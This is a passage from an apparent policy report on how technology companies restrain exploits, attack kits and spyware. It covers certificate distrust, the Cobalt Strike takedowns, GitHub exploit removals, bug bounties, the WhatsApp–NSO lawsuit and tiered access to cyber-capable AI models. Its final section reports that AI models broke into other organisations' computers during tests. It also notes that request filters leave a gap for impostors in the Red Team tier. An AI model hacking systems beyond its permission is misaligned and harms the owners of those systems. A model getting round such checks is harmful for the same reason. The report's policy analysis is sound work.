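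Many attack tools also need a server that sends instructions to the victims' machines. The hosting company can switch the server off, and the company that registered its domain name can stop the name from working. Criminals then look for a more tolerant host. In May 2025 Microsoft and law enforcement agencies in several countries took action against Lumma, a program that steals passwords. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) says that Lumma's operators had routinely hidden their servers behind Cloudflare, a large American network company, before the operation and moved mostly to hosts that cater to criminals after it. Lumma still accounted for more than 35 percent of the servers for password-stealing programs that Recorded Future detected that year, though some of those dated from before the operation.

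Software updates remove the flaw a weapon exploits, not the weapon itself, and they normally have to come from the product's maker. Phones and browsers often install updates automatically within days, but companies tend to test them before installing them on important servers. In early March 2021, Microsoft released emergency repairs for Exchange, its email server program, after hackers began exploiting four flaws in it. About 125,000 servers still lacked the repairs a week later, according to Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*. Installing an update also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

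| Where members block | Who controls it | How quickly it acts | Whom it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code hosts and registries | GitHub and npm (both Microsoft), GitLab and others | Minutes after a decision | Anyone with a copy or another source |
| App stores | Apple and Google | Hours to days | Users of laptops and servers; people who install apps from elsewhere |
| Code-signing certificates | Certificate issuers, including Apple and Microsoft | Hours to days, depending on when machines check | Attackers with stolen keys; users who ignore warnings |
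| Operating-system blocklists | Apple, Google and Microsoft | Hours for known files, often months for drivers | Machines with protection switched off; attackers who rewrite their files |
| Cloud and domain takedowns | Hosting companies and domain registrars, sometimes under court order | Hours to weeks | Customers of hosts that ignore complaints |
| Software updates | The maker of the flawed product | Days to months after the maker learns of the flaw | Owners who don't install them; users of abandoned products |

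Large technology companies are strong in five of the six rows. Takedowns are the exception, because thousands of smaller companies also rent out servers.

### Certificates that browsers stopped trusting

Browser makers have used technical leverage to drive two large companies out of the business of selling website certificates, which resemble the ones for programs. When someone visits a bank's website, the site presents a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that vouches that the site belongs to the bank. The browser accepts the certificate only if the authority is on a list of trusted authorities. A careless authority could issue a certificate to an impostor, who could then pose as the bank.

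Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities, with brands such as VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. On January 19, 2017, someone posted questions about some of its certificates to a public mailing list run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) reports that the investigation found Symantec had let several other organizations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time that their security was deficient. It also reports that many certificates broke rules that authorities and browser makers had agreed on. Symantec said it had wrongly issued 127 certificates, not the 30,000 that Google had mentioned.

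Google withdrew its trust in stages so that websites had time to replace their certificates:

- From December 1, 2017, Chrome would not accept new certificates from Symantec's old systems.
- In April 2018 it stopped accepting those issued before June 1, 2016.
- In October 2018 it rejected nearly all the rest.

The 2016 date came from an earlier sanction. After Symantec issued unauthorized test certificates for Google's domains in 2015, Google required it to record every new certificate in public logs from June 2016. Outsiders could therefore check certificates issued from that date much more easily than earlier ones.

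Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, before any of these dates. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned website owners that sites that kept their old certificates would fail in several major browsers.

Entrust, another long-established authority, lost Google's trust in 2024. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of rule violations and broken promises to improve. Chrome would show a full-page warning on any site with an Entrust certificate issued after November 11 of that year. Certificates issued earlier would work until they expired, which could take up to 398 days, so the sanction would take about 13 months to reach every customer.

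The sanction had gaps. A company could set its own computers to keep trusting Entrust, which made sense for internal websites. Apple's rules also prevented Google from applying its list to Chrome on iPhones. But Apple and Mozilla withdrew their trust too, with cut-off dates of November 15 and November 30. Entrust's chief executive called Google's decision disappointing but said the company understood what had led to it (Wilkinson, 2024, *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*). Early in 2025, Entrust sold its public certificate business to another authority, Sectigo.

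This sanction works for three main reasons. First, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla control the trusted lists that most people's browsers use, so an authority can't find enough customers elsewhere. Second, certificates are public, so anyone can check them for violations of the written rules. Third, an authority can go on issuing certificates after losing their trust, but owners of public websites have no reason to buy certificates that browsers reject.

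It also helped that website owners could get a replacement certificate from dozens of other authorities, often within minutes, so browser makers could punish an authority without putting its customers out of business. Testers who lost a specialized tool, however, might have no equivalent.

The browser makers also had to avoid looking like a cartel. Their different cut-off dates for Entrust suggest separate decisions. *Symantec Legacy PKI*, a page from the Chromium project, which develops Chrome's underlying software, calls the earlier sanction against Symantec the result of a "consensus of cross-browser efforts". A coalition's lawyers would probably advise against that wording, especially since Google had by then set up its own certificate authority.

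### The campaign against pirated Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial kit for simulating what an attacker does after getting into a network. The operator runs a control server, and small programs called Beacons on the invaded computers contact it for instructions. The American security company Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, checks buyers and rejects about as many licence applications as it approves. Criminals get round the checks by using "cracked" copies, which have had their licence protection removed.

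In 2021 attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's public health service. They took control of more than 80 percent of its computer system and forced the organization of over 100,000 people offline, according to Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives*. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* links ransomware associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries.

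Microsoft and Fortra joined with Health-ISAC, a nonprofit through which healthcare organizations share information about threats. On March 31, 2023, a federal court in New York allowed the three to disrupt the servers and domain names that criminals were using with the cracked copies.

The case relied heavily on copyright. American law generally protects hosting companies from liability for what their customers do, but makes an exception for intellectual property. Richard Boscovich, a Microsoft lawyer, told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that this made copyright the "biggest hammer possible" against reluctant hosts. Fortra owned the copyright in Cobalt Strike, and Microsoft argued that some of the ransomware contained Microsoft code. The court let the companies seize domain names before telling the people who had registered them, which American courts rarely permit. To justify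 the secrecy, the companies had to show harm to the public, not just to their own businesses.

Fortra could identify the cracked copies because every Cobalt Strike licence has a number, called a watermark, that appears in its Beacons. Microsoft wrote software to find likely control servers, contact them, download a Beacon and read the number. If Fortra had never issued that number, or knew that someone had stolen it, the software emailed a takedown request to the hosting company. It sent a couple of thousand emails a day, using more than 30 templates for different countries' laws. Police could ask for a pause if a takedown would spoil an investigation.

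Microsoft searched its own cloud service first, to avoid the embarrassment of demanding takedowns while hosting cracked copies itself. It also pointed the seized domain names at its own servers, so infected computers contacted Microsoft instead of the criminals. Microsoft passed the computers' IP addresses to Internet providers, which could alert the owners.

Police joined in on a large scale in the last week of June 2024, after an investigation of more than two and a half years. Britain's National Crime Agency coordinated Operation Morpheus against 690 copies of the kit at 129 Internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of them, or 86 percent, were offline. Police took some down by seizing servers, and providers took down others after receiving warnings.

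In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorized copies of Cobalt Strike observed "in the wild" had fallen by 80 percent in two years. It said takedowns now took less than a week on average in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. The 80 percent figure refers to copies seen daily, according to ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow*, but Fortra didn't explain how it calculated it.

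The podcast, recorded seven months earlier, gives some idea of where the number came from. Jason Lyons, the Microsoft investigator who led the technical work, said the daily count of active servers had dropped from about 1,000 to "a couple hundred", a fall of roughly 80 percent. Fortra's Bob Erdman, in the same conversation, put the reduction at more than 50 percent. They may have used different data or different starting dates.

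A fall in the number of live servers doesn't necessarily mean a fall in attacks. The number online on a given day is roughly the number set up per day multiplied by how many days each one lasts. Suppose, hypothetically, that criminals set up 30 servers a day and each lasts 35 days. About 1,050 would be online at any time. If takedowns cut the lifetime to seven days, 210 would be online, 80 percent fewer, even though criminals were setting up just as many as before. The shorter lifetime would still help against slow attacks, such as the one on Ireland's health service, where the intruders moved through the network for weeks before they demanded a ransom. It might make little difference to attacks that finish within days.

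Other companies' counts don't show a comparable fall. Recorded Future found only a slight decline in Cobalt Strike servers between 2024 and 2025, and Bridewell still ranked the kit first in 2025, with more than 6,000 addresses over the year. These counts show that Cobalt Strike remained in wide use, but they don't disprove Fortra's figure, because they don't separate cracked copies from licensed ones, and Lyons's numbers suggest that most of the fall had happened by mid-2024.

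Attackers also appear to have turned to other tools, most importantly Sliver, a free, open-source kit that the security company Bishop Fox released in 2020. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026) reports that detections of Sliver rose 58 percent, moving it past Cobalt Strike into first place. Recorded Future, by contrast, found that RedGuard replaced Sliver in fifth place in 2025, while Bridewell ranked Sliver second. The rankings probably differ because each company scans differently and tracks a different set of tools.

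Some of this shift might have happened without the campaign, since Sliver was already a popular alternative among attackers when Darktrace (2024), a British security company, described it. But the campaign gave criminals a reason to switch. Lyons said "There's always another tool", and Erdman told ITPro that he had expected some criminals to use other kits or move their servers to places where Fortra and the police have less reach.

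The legal method used against Cobalt Strike would be much weaker against Sliver. Sliver's open-source licence lets anyone copy and use it, so there are no pirated copies to remove, and nobody issues licence numbers that could distinguish a tester from a criminal. Ordinary office software is even harder to block. ReliaQuest (2026), a security company, reports that between December 2025 and February 2026 attackers' preferred way of controlling invaded computers was remote-management software, which IT departments also use to fix employees' laptops.

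The campaign probably made crime slower and more expensive, which was all that some of its participants expected. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, told Pallardy in *Microsoft Teams Up to Take Legal Action Against Cybercriminals* that he welcomed anything that slowed criminals down or made them distrust each other. Nobody has shown that the campaign reduced the number of successful attacks. The tool's owner wanted the crackdown and supplied the evidence, an advantage that a coalition would often lack.

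### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

On March 10, 2021, about a week after Microsoft repaired the flaws in Exchange, Vietnamese security researcher Nguyen Jang posted a demonstration exploit for them on GitHub. GitHub, which Microsoft has owned since 2018, soon removed it. At least ten state-backed hacking groups had already attacked Exchange servers, and as many as 100,000 servers were infected.

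Many people alleged that GitHub had acted for its owner, Microsoft, according to TechRadar's *GitHub reveals cunning plan to identify malware and exploits hosted on platform*. The exploit drew attention to Microsoft's mistakes in its Exchange software. Tenable's *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* raises a security objection, that the removal prevented defenders from studying the code while attackers kept breaking into servers. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, argued that public exploits can push organizations to install patches.

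In CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, a GitHub spokesperson replied that the company's rules banned code for a recently disclosed flaw that attackers were actively exploiting. Some outsiders supported the removal because small organizations often can't install patches quickly, and an easily available exploit would let more criminals attack them. This argument doesn't depend on who made Exchange, but it would have been more convincing if someone without a stake in the product had made the decision.

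The removal had little effect on access to the code. Copies stayed up on other sites, including GitHub's competitor GitLab, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021).

That April, GitHub proposed new rules and asked for comments. Security researchers disliked the first draft, and GitHub changed it. Under the final version, announced in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021), GitHub explicitly allows dual-use software and assumes that people who post it mean well. It bans using its platform in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as downtime or lost data, and lets users appeal.

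GitHub can restrict a dual-use project in rare cases of very widespread abuse, if attackers are using its site to deliver the code. It normally does this by requiring people to log in to see the project, and it tries to keep the restriction temporary. It may delete the code as a last resort.

These rules might have led to a different decision in 2021. In its public defence, GitHub said that attackers were exploiting the flaw, but didn't say that they were fetching Jang's code from its site. If they had been, GitHub could still have removed the code under the rules, because Jang had posted it as a gist, GitHub's format for short pieces of code, and the rules list gists as a case where requiring a login isn't possible.

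The argument resumed in May 2026 over a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse, who had published exploits for six zero-days in Microsoft products within six weeks. The researcher accused Microsoft of refusing to communicate and deleting the account they had used to report flaws. GitHub banned the researcher around May 23. They moved to GitLab, which suspended them a few days later for hosting weaponized exploits, according to Notebookcheck (2026).

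Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits* says that GitHub gave no reason for the ban and calls the ban useless for security because the code was already public. But GitHub had a stronger case for acting than in 2021, because no patch was available when the researcher published these exploits, and attackers are known to have used at least three of them. Microsoft's *A shared responsibility* (2026) argues that publishing flaws without warning the maker puts customers at risk.

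GitLab's decision is some evidence against the conflict-of-interest charge against GitHub. Microsoft doesn't own GitLab, which had left Jang's exploit up in 2021. The two competing hosts reached the same conclusion about exploits for unrepaired flaws, although that doesn't establish GitHub's motives.

Banning the researcher from both sites didn't stop them from publishing. They moved to a personal blog and had disclosed a tenth zero-day by August 13, as TechRadar's *Microsoft's nemesis returns* reports. In September they revealed they were a former Microsoft employee and released another exploit, according to Kovacs's *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* (2026).

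Coalition members would often face a conflict of interest, because they make many of the products that people write exploits for. In an emergency, a member could hide an exploit for its own product for an hour or two, but someone unconnected to the product should then decide whether it stays hidden. The member should also publish the reason for hiding it. Otherwise researchers may suspect that the coalition exists to protect its members' reputations, and they may stop reporting flaws to those members.

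### How dual-use software compares with certificates

Phone apps come closest to meeting the conditions that made the browsers' sanction work. The two main app stores are the gatekeepers, and an ordinary iPhone won't run an app without Apple's approval. Violations are harder to detect than with certificates, because an app can pass review and download harmful code later. People also need a gatekeeper's consent to use a hosted AI model.

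Cobalt Strike met only the condition about visible violations, which it met because Fortra could recognize its own licence numbers. Criminals could rent servers almost anywhere, and after a takedown they could install their copy on another one. Sliver meets none of the conditions well. A scan may find a Sliver server, but it can't show whether the person running it has permission to test the target.

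A published exploit can move to a new website in minutes, as the Nightmare Eclipse case showed. But exploits share a weakness with certificates, because both depend on something another company controls. A software maker that repairs the flaw an exploit uses doesn't have to find every copy of the exploit or decide whether the person holding one is a tester or a thief.

However, repairs reach fewer computers than browser changes do. Chrome normally updates itself, so Google could change its trusted list on most users' computers without any action from them. The owners of those 125,000 Exchange servers had to install the repair themselves. Members would therefore probably prevent more harm by making repairs faster and more automatic than by tracking down copies of exploits. Kits like Cobalt Strike would still need takedowns, because attackers use them after breaking in and the kits don't depend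 on any particular flaw.

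## Using purchases, contracts and lawsuits

Besides taking down or blocking software, a technology company can use its market leverage to influence the people and firms that make or sell it. It can write rules into its contracts, refuse to supply a seller, attach conditions to its purchases and investments, pay for reports of flaws, or sue.

### Terms, supplies and investments

Anyone who opens an account accepts the company's terms of service. If the terms ban attacks, the company can close an attacker's account without proving a crime, and it can sue for breach of contract. But an attacker who signed up under a false name loses little when the account closes.

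A company can also refuse to supply a known seller. In July 2021 Amazon's cloud business shut down accounts linked to NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the phone spyware Pegasus, after Amnesty International reported that NSO was using Amazon's servers. NSO went on selling Pegasus. Amazon made the decision alone, so it avoided most of the legal risk of a joint boycott.

Conditions on suppliers work best when the supplier needs the buyer's business. Microsoft already prohibits security firms from selling attack tools if they receive its early warnings. Coalition members could put a similar clause in their purchasing contracts, or require suppliers to check who buys their testing kits. A firm that earns $50 million a year from members and $5 million from exploits would probably give up the exploits, but a broker that sells nothing to members could ignore the conditions.

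Investment gives even less control, because sellers can raise money elsewhere. In 2020 Microsoft sold its stake in AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company, and said that a minority investor couldn't supervise such a business closely enough. In October 2025 the spyware maker NSO confirmed that a group of American investors had bought the company.

### Rewards for reporting flaws

A bug bounty is a reward that a company pays to people who report vulnerabilities in its products. Those people could instead sell to an exploit broker, which buys zero-days and resells them, usually to governments.

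Brokers tend to offer more for exploits than the software's makers do. In October 2025 Apple doubled its top reward to $2 million, for a chain of exploits as powerful as commercial spyware, and said that bonuses could bring the total above $5 million. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offered $5 million to $7 million for breaking into an iPhone in its 2024 price list. The Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $20 million in 2023. The gap was similar for WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. A hacking contest that Meta sponsored in 2025 offered $1 million for taking over WhatsApp without any action by the user, while Crowdfense's list offered $3 million to $5 million for WhatsApp exploits.

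These lists are advertisements, and actual prices may differ. One research firm's prices in 2017 were three to five times those on the public list of another broker, Zerodium, according to an excerpt in blkstone's *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights* (2017). But brokers often pay in instalments and stop if the product's maker fixes the flaw. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) concludes that malicious buyers will almost always pay more than the maker.

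Many researchers still choose the bounty, since it is legal, brings public credit and doesn't leave them wondering who will be hacked. Brokers also have little interest in most flaws, because they mainly want ways into phones, browsers and messaging apps.

The largest companies could afford to match the brokers' prices. Twenty iPhone exploit chains a year at $7 million each would cost Apple $140 million, a tiny part of its profits. Whether this would hurt attackers depends on how many flaws are left to find. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, describes a disagreement about this. The security expert Dan Geer thought vulnerabilities were rare enough for the US government to corner the market, while Bruce Schneier thought they were plentiful. Buying and fixing 20 usable flaws in a product would greatly hinder attackers who had 50 to choose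 from, but would barely affect attackers who had 5,000.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Nobody can count the flaws that remain, but researchers can estimate the rediscovery rate, which is how often one person finds a flaw that somebody else already knows about. This rate matters for bounties because repairing a flaw also makes it useless to anyone who was keeping it secret.

Ablon and Bogart had unusual access to the stock of a private exploit developer, which they called BUSBY. They studied 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 and checked whether outsiders had found and disclosed the underlying flaws. Outsiders had disclosed about 40 percent of the flaws over the whole period. When the researchers analyzed the stock year by year, removing exploits with disclosed flaws at the end of each year, the median annual loss was 5.76 percent.

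Suppose a rival holds 100 zero-days and outsiders find 6 percent of them each year. After one year 94 are still secret. If the rate r stays constant and the rival adds nothing, the share left after t years is

(1 − r)ᵗ.

At 6 percent a year, 73 of the 100 would remain after five years and 54 after ten. A bounty program that doubled the rate to 12 percent would still leave 88 after the first year.

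In the study's other main result, Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lives 6.9 years on average, assuming a constant risk of exposure. That implies a faster loss of about 13.5 percent a year, which would leave only 48 of the 100 after five years. This rate probably differs from the 6 percent figure because the lifetime estimate uses only 127 exploits, excluding those whose status was unclear and those that had stopped working because someone had rewritten the code for other reasons. A coalition planning its bounties should therefore treat 6 percent as the low end of what the study supports.

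Hanno Böck, a security journalist, thought the data too weak to support almost any conclusion. BUSBY's identity is secret, it had an interest in the result, and 20 to 30 flaws were missing because they were too sensitive to share. He also objected that the study measured how often the public finds a secret flaw, when the policy question was how often a hostile government does. Ablon and Bogart had themselves called the assumption that the two rates are similar "weak". Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, noted that the rate for rival governments could be lower, since they may search different products. For a bounty program, however, public discovery is the right measure because it leads to repairs.

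Herr and colleagues got a higher figure from public records. They examined 2,679 serious vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and found that 12.7 percent had been reported by at least two independent parties. The rate ranged from 3.5 percent for OpenSSL to 21.9 percent for Android.

That corrected a July 2017 estimate by Herr and colleagues, who had put the rate at 15 to 20 percent within a year. They had also suggested that rediscovery of flaws kept secret by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. Herr and Schneier (2017) withdrew that claim in *What You See Is What You Get*, explaining that many of the Chrome duplicates were automatic reports from Google's own testing system or repeat reports from one person. Before the revised data appeared, a blog post, *Did not ever look at the data* (2017),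 argued that even 15 percent couldn't be right and that fuzzers had inflated the numbers.

The records also miss some rediscoveries. Two groups found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. People have little reason to report a flaw once a repair is available, so a quick repair lowers the number of recorded rediscoveries.

The 5.76 and 12.7 percent figures therefore measure different things. The 5.76 percent figure is the yearly loss from a secret stock of flaws, while 12.7 percent is the share of publicly reported flaws that more than one party reported, mostly within a few months. Flaws that many people look for and report are probably easier to find than flaws a specialist firm keeps for sale.

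### Whether AI has raised the rate

Open-source maintainers began to see many more duplicate bug reports in 2026. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, said reports had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years, and that most were now correct. He added that every day two people were finding the same bug, which had "never happened before" (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, flaws found with AI surface among several researchers at once, "often on the same day".

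Other projects have had similar experiences. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups using AI were finding the same flaws before fixes were public. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once. That share is more than twice the 2017 average, but it is one developer's rough impression of one project.

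An increase in the number of people searching could explain much of the rise, even if nobody has become more skilled. Suppose each group has a 3 percent chance of finding a particular flaw in a given year. The chance that at least one group finds it is about 6 percent with two groups searching and about 35 percent with 14.

Two experiments tested whether models can rediscover known flaws, and their results differed. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) took 95 vulnerabilities that their company's AI system had found in eight open-source projects and gave ten small, cheap models the relevant files without describing the flaws. The best model found 65 of the 95 in four attempts, and all ten together found 85. Three of the models, with twelve attempts between them, found 70 for $66.

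By contrast, *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested models on six software flaws publicly linked to Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model. GPT-5.5 found two of them, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none, though all three had the right file. Six flaws are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, and stronger models have come out since.

Neither experiment measures a yearly rate, because in practice nobody tells a searcher which file to examine. Both also used flaws that AI had already found, while a human specialist's secret stock may contain other kinds. The Simecek team's models did worst on code written in C, the language of much basic Internet software. How people organize the search matters too. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic had 45 AI agents look for flaws as a coordinated group. They found surprisingly few of the flaws that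 independent agents had found.

The rediscovery rate has therefore clearly risen for open-source flaws that AI finds easily, but nobody has published a comparable figure for secret stocks. If a third of a secret stock were rediscovered each year, 67 of the rival's 100 zero-days would be left after one year and about 30 after three.

Even such a large rise might not ruin the exploit trade. One development team told Ablon and Bogart that its customers were content if an exploit stayed secret for twelve months. Attackers can also use AI to replace the exploits they lose. To keep 100 zero-days while losing a third each year, a group needs 33 new ones a year. The group in Changsha that Anthropic caught was finding more than a dozen possible zero-days a month.

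AI has also made bounties harder to run. SRLabs' *AI verification bottleneck* reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 to reduce low-quality reports. Most flaws that companies pay for would probably never have hurt anyone. According to CyberScoop, the security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 AI-discovered vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 percent. That is about the same share as for other flaws. At a hypothetical $10,000 each, all 1,061 would have cost $10.6 million, or about $758,000 for each one that attackers used.

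When a model can find a flaw for a few dollars, a coalition gets less from paying outsiders to search. It could instead run the models on its members' products and spend the savings on people who check and repair the flaws, especially in open-source projects that can't afford staff. Large rewards would still make sense for working attacks on phones and messaging apps, where brokers compete for the same researchers.

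### WhatsApp's lawsuit against NSO

WhatsApp's case against NSO is the most important test of a technology company's power to sue a seller. In May 2019, NSO used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. WhatsApp sued in a California federal court that October, claiming that NSO had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal law against hacking), a similar California law, and WhatsApp's terms of service.

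NSO first argued that it shared the immunity of the governments it worked for. An appeals court rejected this in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled for WhatsApp on all three claims without a trial. She found that NSO had sent messages through WhatsApp's California servers 43 times in May 2019 (Rijo, 2026, *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*). She also penalized NSO for refusing to hand over evidence she had ordered it to produce, according to EPIC's *NSO Group liable under CFAA for hacking WhatsApp servers*.

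In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages against NSO, about 376 times as much. That October, Judge Hamilton ruled the punitive damages excessive and limited them to nine times the compensation. Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) gives the final judgment as $4,447,190, which is less than Crowdfense had offered for one way to break into an iPhone.

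The injunction was a bigger threat to NSO. Hamilton's order of November 2025 permanently bars the company from creating WhatsApp accounts, collecting data from the service or developing software that interacts with it, unless WhatsApp consents (Bloomberg Law, *NSO Group Set to Be Blocked From WhatsApp Over Phone Hacking*, 2025). NSO must also delete any code that depends on WhatsApp. It had warned the judge that such an order could "force NSO out of business" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*). In December, Hamilton refused to suspend the order during NSO's appeal, which challenges the finding of liability, the injunction and the damages.

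On June 8, 2026, Meta announced that it was asking the court to hold NSO in contempt. It said WhatsApp had stopped new NSO-linked attempts to trick users into clicking malicious links, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). The evidence came from one Meta investigator, Andrew Blaich, who attributed the links and 23 new accounts to NSO. He said the accounts had technical and behavioral signs that Meta had previously associated with NSO's testing, but he didn't disclose most of those signs.

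Hamilton denied the request on October 16 because WhatsApp hadn't provided the "clear and convincing evidence" that contempt requires. She did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction. WhatsApp had feared that revealing its methods would help spyware companies avoid them, but the judge considered withholding the details "a calculated risk" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). The injunction remains in force, but WhatsApp will have to reveal more if it wants the court to punish a breach.

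### Why Apple gave up its own case

Apple faced the same problem earlier. It sued NSO in November 2021 over attacks on its customers, but asked to drop the case in September 2024 because continuing might expose "vital security information". EPIC, a privacy group, partly blames NSO's habit of withholding evidence. Both explanations may be right, since Apple risked revealing its defenses and might have received little evidence from NSO in return.

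WhatsApp probably found the 2019 attack easier to prove because it had fixed the flaw long before, whereas the detection methods it withheld in 2026 were presumably still in use. This suggests that lawsuits work better for punishing old attacks than for stopping current ones.

Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, told Smalley that demanding such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". But a judge can't just take a company's word for who carried out an attack, particularly when the penalty could ruin the accused. NSO's behavior also makes proof harder. WhatsApp argued that NSO routes its activity through anonymizing systems to hide the very link the court wanted to see, according to MLex's *WhatsApp files reply in support of contempt order against NSO in US* (2026).

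Courts can restrict sensitive evidence to the other side's lawyers and experts, or appoint a neutral expert to examine it. Coalition members could also back up each other's claims. If a cloud provider and a phone maker had each traced the same attack to NSO from different evidence, a court would have less need to know every detail of WhatsApp's methods. The members would have to reach their conclusions separately, or NSO could argue that they were repeating each other.

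### Which sellers depend on technology companies

Market leverage is strongest over sellers that need the members' money, services or goodwill.

| Seller | What it needs from members | What members can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Security firm that sells testing kits to businesses | Contracts, cloud services, early warnings of flaws | Can often make it check its buyers |
| Independent researcher | Payment and credit for reports | Can win over many, but brokers outbid them for the most valuable exploits |
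| Exploit broker that supplies governments | Almost nothing | Can compete for particular flaws |
| Spyware maker that supplies governments | Access to the products it attacks | Can repair flaws, close accounts and win injunctions, but may struggle to prove a breach |
| Criminal seller | Accounts, often under false names | Can close accounts and seize domain names, but can rarely collect damages |

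Unlike a broker, a spyware maker needs its product to keep working on another company's platform, which is a weakness. NSO warned that it might go out of business, which suggests that it depended heavily on WhatsApp. But WhatsApp couldn't have alleged a breach without technical means of detecting it.

Members have little influence over companies that work only for governments. These companies are paid from public budgets, and can treat legal costs and damages as a business expense if their customers value the product enough. Their governments may also protect them from foreign courts. A seller that lost its American cloud account or investors could look for replacements in a country that wanted its tools.

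Criminal sellers have even less to lose, because they often take payment in cryptocurrency, hide their names and live where an American judgment has no effect. Microsoft and Fortra's lawsuit over pirated Cobalt Strike was useful because it didn't depend on finding the criminals.

Members therefore have the most influence over sellers that already have reputations and honest customers to protect. Making those firms check their buyers is still worthwhile, because criminals and repressive governments sometimes get their tools from respectable suppliers. But if the conditions are too burdensome, some firms will stop selling to members and rely on government customers instead.

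## Controlling access to members' own AI models

Coalition members have the most control over software they make themselves. A company that hosts an AI model can refuse a customer without a court order, a takedown notice or anyone else's help. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used that power to give defenders models that could find and exploit software flaws, and withheld those abilities from the public. In the same year, several companies' models broke into other organizations' computers during tests, before any customer could misuse them.

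### How staged access works

The process starts with testing what an unreleased model can do. One test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that academic researchers built from real vulnerabilities in popular software. In each task, the model must turn a reported flaw into a working exploit. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes the results from May 2026. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. No other combination of model and agent software solved 15 or more.

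If the model scores high enough to worry its maker, the company chooses who may use it first. Anthropic picked organizations whose software many others rely on. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. OpenAI preferred to set criteria and let people apply. It explained in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

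Applicants then have to prove who they are. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an organization gives details about itself and the person applying, describes its security work, and confirms that it has certain protections against intruders. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. It asks about protections because someone who steals an approved customer's access key doesn't have to pass any check. Customers in Anthropic's lowest tier have until December 15, 2026, to stop using such keys. Until then, their keys expire every seven days.

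After a customer is approved, classifiers still check each request and block whatever the customer's tier doesn't cover. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers in October. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports how many of the 50 tasks in a cyber test the filters blocked at different levels of access to Claude Opus 5.5.

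| Level of access | Who can get it | What it covers | Tasks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Reviewing and repairing one's own code | 50 |
| Defense | Verified organizations and individuals | Also malware analysis, incident response and checking that flaws are real | 46 |
| Red Team | Verified organizations | Also penetration testing with permission | 0 |
| Specialized | A limited set of organizations, reviewed with the US government | The fewest safeguards | Not reported |

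In the Red Team tier, the model completed 34 of the 50 tasks, as many as with no safeguards. The filters would therefore do little to stop a criminal who had passed as a tester. Protection in that tier depends on the identity check and on Anthropic noticing misuse afterwards.

To detect misuse, a company needs records of how customers use its models. Anthropic normally requires customers in the program to let it keep their data, and people review what its automated systems flag. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support this human review, so most customers can't use the program there. Some organizations with an exemption, though, can use the program without Anthropic keeping any data. OpenAI warns that it may limit its most permissive models where it can't see how customers use them, particularly on other companies' platforms.

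The company can let in more users as it gains experience, and it can also take access away. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a customer's access.

### Who got access

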